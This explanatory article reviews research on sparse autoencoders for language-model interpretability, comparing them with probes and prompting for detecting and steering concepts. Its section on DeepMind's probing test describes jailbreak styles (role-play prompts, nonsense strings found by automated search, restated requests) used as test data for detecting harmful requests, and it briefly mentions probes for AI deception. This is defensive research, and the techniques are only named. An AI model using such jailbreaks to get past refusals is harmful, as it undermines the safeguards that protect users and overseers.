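# How to judge sparse autoencoders: beating baselines on known tasks or discovering unknown concepts

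## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is in dispute?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into pieces that people can name. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to neuroscientists who suspected that the brain represents a scene with a few active units out of a large stock. When researchers in the 1990s used that principle to break natural images into components, the components matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

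Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues set out the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023): sample a model's internal activity, train an SAE on it, and interpret the results automatically. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did much the same with a tiny one-layer model. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

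### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be thought of as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious way to find out what information an activation carries is to see what makes each neuron respond.

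Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of more than 512 concepts must overlap a little. This overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present in any one token.

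An activation made of two numbers can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.73) is two units of d₂. It is also three units of d₂ plus one unit each of d₁ and d₃, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. The activation alone doesn't determine which reading is right. Sparse autoencoders are called "sparse" because they assume that few concepts are active at a time, and this assumption selects the first reading.

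Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Bricken and colleagues give an example in which polysemanticity lowers a model's loss without superposition. The model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, three tokens remain equally likely the rest of the time, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, two tokens always remain equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

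The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is also an approximation. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples, and any flaw in this assumption affects SAEs, which rely on it.

### How the autoencoder works

Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and store the activations from one place inside it, without labeling the text or the activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

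The encoder then turns each activation x into one value per feature:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a single number, and training sets both. The value is zero unless x points far enough along wᵢ, and a feature is active on a token when its value is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Researchers choose its size, and they usually give it many more features than the activation has dimensions, because superposition implies more concepts than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features were active on an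 average token.

Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature values, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. In the example with three arrows, both readings reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active feature, because its feature values add up to 2 rather than 5. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction to match, which would make nothing sparser.

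The L1 penalty grows with the size of each value, so it pulls active values below where they should be, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, the best value for the single active feature above is 1.8, although the true amount is 2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping only the k largest values for each token and setting the rest to zero. Values of k between 32 and 150 are common, according to Barez and colleagues. Other variants, such as JumpReLU, learn a threshold for each feature instead.

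The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of those features, so that has to be checked afterwards. There is no list of a language model's real concepts to compare a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether a dictionary was good, but found nothing satisfactory, so they combined several signals, including reading through features by hand.

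### From a sentence to named features

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The model computes an activation for each token, and the dictionary of about a million features turns each activation into a long row of values, nearly all zero. One feature fires on "be" in phrases like "want to be", and another fires on the word "alone". A third, number 22,623, fires when somebody expresses a wish for time or space to themselves, and it is active from "alone" onwards. A feature for sadness and grief becomes active on "John feels", although no sad word has appeared.

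The researchers then set the active features to zero one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the model's next-word prediction between "sad" and "happy". The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. The two word-level features fired strongly but had smaller effects.

An SAE supplies only the feature's number, 22,623, and its value for each token. The feature's name comes from the texts where that value is high, such as "I need to be alone for a while". People can read these texts for a few dozen features but not realistically for a million, so they use a language model instead, a method called auto-interpretation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe the standard procedure in an Alignment Forum post. Researchers give the model the passages where the feature fires most strongly, a sample from each band of weaker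 firing, and some random passages where it does not fire. The model then writes a description of what makes the feature fire.

A second step tests the description. The language model uses it to estimate how strongly the feature fires on new, unlabelled passages, and the score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the real values. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting the scores by how often each feature fires. Otherwise, a dictionary can get a good average score from thousands of interpretable but rare features, even if a few uninterpretable features that are always active account for most of the reconstruction.

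A description of a feature can be accurate for the texts on which the feature fires and still mislead, because the feature may not fire on other texts that fit the description. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. "Arabic script" is a fair name for it, yet the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in several places where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring this kind of gap than measuring whether a feature fires on the right things.

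### Probes, steering and prompting

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that detects one concept from a model's activations. To train one, the user collects texts with and without the concept and fits one weight for each number in the activation. This amounts to finding the direction that best separates the two groups. Because training needs labeled examples, the user has to know which concept to look for in advance.

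Steering means changing activations while a model generates text, so that the output shows a chosen concept. With an SAE, the researcher fixes a feature's value and lets the model continue from the altered activation. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Researchers can also steer without an SAE, by moving activations along a direction computed from labelled examples.

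Prompting can do both jobs without access to activations. A user can detect a concept by asking a language model whether a text contains it, and can steer the model by instructing it to include the concept in its answer.

### Three hopes

Researchers wanted more from SAEs than another way to do these jobs. In an exchange reproduced alongside the post by Smith and colleagues, one team member recalls that the initial hopes were to find "unknown unknowns", represent them crisply and, ideally, decompose the model completely. A tool could meet one of these goals and fail to meet the others.

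A complete decomposition would list every concept a model really uses. Some people hoped to build a safety case on such a list, a plan known as enumerative safety, which requires interpretability to be exhaustive and accurate. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but found features for about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. The list also changes with the size of the dictionary. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and it is hard to say which count is correct. Smith and colleagues doubt that a canonical set of true concepts exists.

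Crispness requires each concept to have one feature that is active whenever the concept is present and inactive otherwise, so that reading one value is enough to detect the concept. The missed "al-" is a small failure of crispness. Barez and colleagues describe a more systematic failure called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay at zero on "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires there.

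The remaining hope is that a dictionary will reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. It can do this even if it misses some concepts and blurs others. The concept itself may already be familiar. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who knows what "surprise" is but not that it predicts clicks on headlines. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who takes part in the exchange, says he had always treated SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. He grants that people who had counted on a complete and accurate account probably need to change their view substantially.

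### The dispute

In large comparisons in 2025, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering concepts that the experimenters had picked beforehand. Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after its own probing experiments disappointed. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were the advance people had hoped for, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines, though they did not call SAEs useless. Others replied that the experiments had tested the wrong thing. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise better, so the probing results were weak evidence about completeness or crispness. Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs lost on tasks where the user supplies the concept, but are strong where the user does not yet know the concept and needs the method to find it. Members of the DeepMind team had also called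 discovery promising, though one contributor to the exchange thought it still unclear whether SAEs generate hypotheses any better than alternatives that are easier to set up or need no access to a model's activations.

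## How do sparse autoencoders compare with probes and prompts on known concepts?

Three comparisons from 2025 were central to the dispute. Two tested only detection, and the third also tested steering. All three used Gemma 2, a family of open models for which Google DeepMind had published a large collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. This makes the results easier to compare, but a weakness in Gemma Scope could affect all three.

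### Detecting a concept from labelled examples

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. Some labels are simple, such as whether a New York place name is in Manhattan. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers trained probes to predict each label from the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

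The researchers trained five types of baseline probe on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each. For the SAE probes, they ran the activations through an SAE, kept the k features whose average value differed most between the positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone. They used k = 16 and k = 128.

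They scored each probe by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

The argument for SAEs here was that a probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and can easily fit noise, while a probe restricted to 16 meaningful features is less likely to. If so, SAE probes should have the advantage when the data are poor. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and tested some probes on texts unlike the training texts.

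They also wanted to avoid a trap. If you train many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test set, you will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. So they imitated a practitioner who has a set of methods and must choose one before seeing the test data, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on held-out validation data and then records its AUC on the test data. The researchers did this once with the baselines only and once with SAE probes added:

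gain from SAEs = test AUC (best of baselines and SAE probes) − test AUC (best of baselines)

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly because some SAE probes that scored best on the validation data did worse on the test data than the baselines they replaced. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful average gain. Choosing probes by validation score doesn't work with noisy labels, because the validation labels are noisy too, so the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe and found that the SAE probe did not do better.

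Kantamneni and colleagues admit that they used test results to decide which SAEs and which values of k to carry forward, which gives the SAEs a small unfair advantage. Two other choices worked against the SAEs. They chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and they added several SAE probes at once, which gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that did well by luck. To check whether the extra probes explained the result, they compared the best SAE probe directly with the baselines, and it still did worse. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has its own SAEs, and tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was much smaller than the spread between individual SAEs.

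The probes in the main experiments used only the last token, but evidence for a concept can be anywhere in a text. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a dataset about bioweapons when they took each feature's highest value across all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But Anthropic's baseline had taken the highest value of each raw number in the activation, which works badly because a single raw number usually has no meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a baseline probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to. When they allowed both the SAE probes and the baseline to use either one token or many, the share on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

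With so few datasets, the difference between 19.6% and 8.7% is only about half a dozen wins, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the case shows how easily an SAE advantage can come from a weak baseline. The same doubt applies to a 2025 result by Gallifant and colleagues, who found that SAE probes outperformed baselines on safety-related datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE probes in that study used many tokens, while the baselines used only one.

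### When the concept comes from the SAE's own labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took their concepts from descriptions of SAE features. For each of four settings (two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2), they drew 500 descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with automatic descriptions, and treated each one as a concept to detect. Each concept therefore has at least one feature that is supposed to represent it, which favors the SAEs.

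For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses containing it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses without it. The test set also included deliberately difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the resulting direction as a detector. It reached an average AUC of 0.942, while the SAE feature with the matching description reached 0.695.

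Much of this gap seems to come from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used the 144 labelled examples to find the best feature in the dictionary, the SAE score rose to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap. So the dictionary usually contained a decent detector, but the published descriptions led to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues say that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

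This is only a partial defence of the SAE. Someone who has 144 labelled examples can compute the difference-in-means direction and do better without training an SAE. Wu and colleagues estimate that the examples cost less than a cent per concept. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to activations, scored 0.914. Many of these concepts must therefore be recognisable from vocabulary alone, at least in text that a language model wrote on request, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to concepts that are hard to spot.

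### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

The best argument for SAE probes was that they might work better in new situations. A probe can succeed in training by picking up an accidental pattern, such as formatting, and fail when that pattern disappears. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind thought that a probe using a few interpretable features should be less prone to this. To check, they trained probes to detect users who ask for something harmful, then tested them on jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. A jailbreak is text that a user adds to a request to get past the model's refusals.

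Smith and colleagues took harmful training requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They wrapped the harmful requests in four jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and a string of nonsense characters found by automated search. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. For the unfamiliar test, they changed the source datasets, used two new jailbreaks, and replaced the word-counting trick with others, such as asking the model to repeat the request in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

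A linear probe on all the activation values, which the team calls "dense", had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Somewhere between 5 and 20 features were enough to get close to the dense probe on familiar data, but contrary to the team's prediction, those sparse probes got clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

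The researchers suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had seen too little chat, so they trained SAEs on conversations, both from scratch and by fine-tuning the old ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. They also tried two ways of choosing features and several ways of combining tokens. Finally, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was about 0.002 lower on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones, so the reconstruction leaves out something that matters for this task.

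The set-up worked against the SAEs in one way, because the team had used SAE features to find formatting quirks in the training data and removed them before the comparison, which presumably helped the dense probe too. A larger limitation is that the baseline scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. Smith and colleagues said in advance that coming close would count in the SAE's favour, and a team member wrote afterwards that what bothered him was the size of the gap. That seems reasonable, but the result covers one concept in one model and doesn't establish a general rule. Smith and colleagues mention a similar result from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whose linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

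Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern on eight datasets where they changed the test texts, by translating them or swapping historical figures for cartoon characters. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French, which helps explain the drop. Its description mentioned living rooms but gave no reason to suspect that the language mattered.

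Marks thinks a fair test would let someone use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe can rely on, rather than just limit how many. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something like this on three tasks where SAE probes had done badly. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then trained probes on only the top-ranked ones. On the two tasks that best fit the idea, going from eight features to one raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost when the texts changed. The ranking also relied on descriptions like the one for "living room", which leave out what went wrong.

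### Steering against a prompt

Wu and colleagues used the same concepts to test steering. For each concept, they had the model answer ten everyday instructions while each method pushed the answer towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score 0, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0.

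For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. They also fine-tuned Gemma on the positive examples, for instance with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detection and steering. The table shows scores averaged over both model sizes and all four layers.

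| Method in AxBench | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts. Prompting scored roughly 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE stayed below 0.2 on both. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but prompting would plausibly improve as models get better at following instructions.

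The paper's subtitle is *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, but only some of the baselines did so at steering. Difference-in-means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, a modest lead. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but worse than the SAE at steering. Using labels to choose the SAE feature improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept doesn't always make the model produce it.

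Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of each steering method separately for every concept, trying 14 values on half of the instructions and scoring on the other half. They also tested a different way of applying the SAE feature. The SAEs were still at a disadvantage in two ways. For the smaller model, the available SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma, but the researchers steered the version tuned to follow instructions. The method also chose each SAE feature because its description matched the concept, which Wu and colleagues accept at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

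### Do better-chosen features close the gap?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) followed up on this point in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A description based on the texts where a feature fires may not match what amplifying the feature does. In one of their examples, a Gemma feature fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another feature, which promotes the word "hair", makes the model mention hair in a normal sentence.

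Arad and colleagues devised a cheap test to tell such features apart. They first list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

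P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature turned up − P without it

The "hair" feature's output score is 0.81, and the "primary" feature's is about 0.000005. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. Arad and colleagues sampled features from every layer and found that those with high output scores were mostly in the later layers and rarely matched the tokens they fired on.

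Next, they reran the SAE part of AxBench on the larger model and dropped the concepts whose feature had a low output score. The other rows in this table show the scores Wu and colleagues published.

| Steering score on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
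| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But they compare their filtered scores with the published SAE scores, and their own unfiltered run already scored well above those, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the language model that judges the answers is unstable. Compared with that unfiltered run, the strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Whatever raised the unfiltered score might have raised the baselines' scores too, but Arad and colleagues did not rerun the baselines.

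The filter also changes which concepts are compared. In AxBench, every method has to handle every concept. After filtering, the SAE's average covers only the concepts for which it has a feature that steers well, while the averages for prompting and fine-tuning still include the rest. In the separate sample from all layers, a threshold ten times looser than the strictest one still removed about 60% of the features. The result is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know which features are worth steering with than to someone who wants to steer a particular concept, since its feature may have been removed. Even with the filter, the SAE scored about half as high as prompting.

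Jørgensen and Hansen, who claim in the full title of *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that SAEs *can* outperform simple baselines, went further and replaced the descriptions altogether. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For every pair of a feature and a tag, they measured how reliably and how exclusively the feature fires on posts with that tag, correcting for how common the tag is. They dropped rare tags and features with a low output score, then steered with the 50 best remaining pairs.

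On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, and much better than difference-in-means did there. Jørgensen and Hansen still call SAE steering "not fully competitive with prompting", the only strong baseline they ran on their own concepts. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested LoRA on different concepts and layers. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia descriptions, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand. LoRA might well have scored higher on the simpler concepts too.

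Jørgensen and Hansen say they also departed from AxBench by tuning the steering strength for each feature, where AxBench applied one value to all. But Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for every concept in AxBench, so this probably explains less of the improvement than it appears to. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions, 20 per concept, to choose the strength. Their bigger changes are using labelled posts to decide what each feature means and testing a concept only if some feature fits it. The first gives up the SAE's main selling point, that it needs no labels. The second means that, as with Arad and colleagues, the SAE is never tested on a concept it lacks.

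The SAE nearly matched prompting on the score for including the concept, so the remaining gap must mostly come from following the instruction and writing fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They also think prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since the developers trained the model to obey prompts. That training is a good reason to use a prompt if the goal is just to make the model talk about baseball. But a successful steering experiment is useful evidence that a feature really means "baseball", even if a prompt would have produced a better answer.

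Researchers were still working on how to select features in late summer 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features that correlate best with a behaviour does not give the best steering, and that adding related features the SAE has split off from the same concept could help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features need a strong push from the SAE's weights alone. The similarity between a feature's direction and those of its neighbours partly predicted this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, it predicted whether a feature would steer at all but not how strong a push it needed. Both findings concern the choice among SAE features, so they don't change the comparison with prompting.

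SAEs have beaten baselines on at least one known concept. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in its code. Smith and colleagues consider this a somewhat niche case, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that is probably easy for an SAE to capture.

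## Is beating baselines on known tasks the right test?

SAEs' losses to probes and prompts count heavily against them only if detecting and steering known concepts is a good way to judge them. Smith and colleagues argued that these tasks are a fair test because nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers have to judge a method by what it lets them do. Their critics mostly agree that SAEs should be compared with strong baselines, but disagree about which task to use.

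### The case for the test

Smith and colleagues accept that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. They also note that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that fire don't match crisp explanations perfectly. Without a list of the model's real concepts, it is hard to tell how serious this mismatch is.

SAEs reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations, but this doesn't prove that activations are sums of a few features. *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread of informal forum posts, compared SAEs with clustering, which sorts activations into groups. The two methods' scores fell roughly on one line on a logarithmic plot. StefanHex had spent only a weekend on the experiment and counted the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

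So Smith and colleagues judge SAEs by their usefulness instead. A decent approximation of a model's true features might be enough for some important goals, such as debugging strange behaviour or finding out whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. But Smith and colleagues reason that if SAEs are ever going to help with such goals, they should already make something new possible. One could doubt this, since a tool can be useless until it reaches a certain quality. Yet Marks, their main critic, makes much the same assumption, that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

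The team wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about, that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and where SAEs might have an edge. Detecting harmful requests that use unfamiliar jailbreaks seemed to fit. Even if SAEs failed, later researchers could use the same task to measure whether SAEs had improved. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, already included an experiment by Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model, another task SAEs had done badly on.

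Requiring strong baselines mainly guards against self-deception. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues say they kept getting promising results for SAEs, but the improvement disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They say they really wanted SAEs to win. People who have spent months on a method will probably tune it more carefully than its competitors, so they can easily miss a weak baseline.

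Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had called for this kind of test a year earlier. In May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and when *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out he judged that it had achieved only the first three. For example, he found no demonstration that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods can. A reader asked whether the paper's steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a better experiment would fix a list of edits in advance, then compare how well SAEs and other editing methods made them. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward, because SAEs need a lot of computing power before the first edit.

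Fixing the list of tasks in advance prevents cherry-picking. A dictionary with millions of features will contain some impressive ones, so a researcher who looks through them before choosing a task can almost always find one where the dictionary does well. But fixing the list also excludes cases where the dictionary is useful because it shows the researcher what to look for.

### Why probes start with an advantage

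Peng and colleagues think there is a simple reason why SAEs lose at detecting known concepts. An SAE computes its features from the activation and nothing else, so the features can't contain any information about a label that the activation lacks. If Y is the label, X the activation and F the SAE's features, then

I(Y; F) ≤ I(Y; X)

I(Y; X) is the mutual information between Y and X, the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the activation completely determines a label that is equally likely to be yes or no, it carries one bit of information about the label. By the data processing inequality, the SAE can preserve that bit or lose some of it, but it can't add information about the label.

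Peng and colleagues go further and say that the reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation, and so less information for predicting the concept. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the missing information might be irrelevant to the concept. Experiments have to settle whether it is. In DeepMind's test, a probe on the reconstruction lost almost no performance on familiar data but noticeably more on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

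The inequality also limits only the best possible classifier, and a real probe can do much worse. Suppose an activation is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the label is "yes" when x is above 0.5 or below −0.5. A linear probe fails because it can only cut off one end of the range. An SAE could learn two features, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, −x − 0.5), and a linear probe on those gets every case right by checking whether their sum is above zero. The SAE adds no information, but it makes the existing information usable by a simple probe. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed for this by including small neural networks and boosted decision trees among their baselines, since those can learn such a rule directly from the activations.

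An SAE can beat baselines like those only if its features lead the probe to better rules than the baseline would find. That could happen when labelled examples are scarce or when the test data differ from the training data. The 2025 experiments covered both situations, so SAEs had a chance to win. But there was never much reason to expect a large win, so a loss is weak evidence that the dictionary is bad.

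None of this limits what a person can learn from an SAE. A raw activation may contain everything worth knowing about a text, but it is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, and so is a probe's direction. An SAE feature usually comes with example texts and a description, however imperfect.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, defended the test in an exchange on X that Marks copied to the forum. Nanda argued that a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have produced better probes. Marks disagreed, saying that even a perfect SAE might not have helped much. In his view the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs in particular. He thinks this could have been true, but finds the arguments for it fairly weak.

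An incident from DeepMind's own project supports him. When the team looked for the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to be a feature for question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A sparse probe that relied on this feature would have done well in training but misjudged harmful requests phrased as questions. A probe limited to a few features can still rely on the wrong ones, even if every feature is perfectly crisp.

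Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have one feature or a small cluster for each. They became less confident in this reasoning when the sparse probes did worse. With enough data, a probe learns to ignore noise, so how well it does on unfamiliar data depends on whether it has learned the real signal or an accidental pattern. They considered several possible explanations for the result, including that researchers hadn't yet learned to train SAEs well and that the method was fundamentally flawed. They guess that a mixture is to blame, and say they are now "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

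One commenter on the post suggested that the SAE might have captured the model's own concept of harm instead of the benchmark's. Suppose the model's concept, "schmarmful", overlaps almost completely with the benchmark's but differs in some cases. A dictionary that captured "schmarmful" exactly would lose points on the benchmark, although it would describe the model more accurately. The commenter compared this to a general with foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his own. Understanding their idea helps him predict what they will do, but it may not help him get them to fight honourably in his sense.

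The commenter proposed testing SAEs on the model's own behaviour instead, for example by using them to predict whether it will refuse a request. That would remove the mismatch between the two notions of harm. But the task would still have known labels, so a probe trained on past refusals would have the same information advantage.

Smith and colleagues considered the possibility that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a basic concept and the SAE is working as intended. They still counted the result against SAEs, because people want to detect harmful intent and the SAE was worse at it. Much of the disagreement comes from what people want an SAE for. Someone who wants a detector can reasonably conclude that an SAE is the wrong tool without knowing why it failed, but judging whether the dictionary describes the model correctly requires knowing the reason, which the probing scores don't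 provide.

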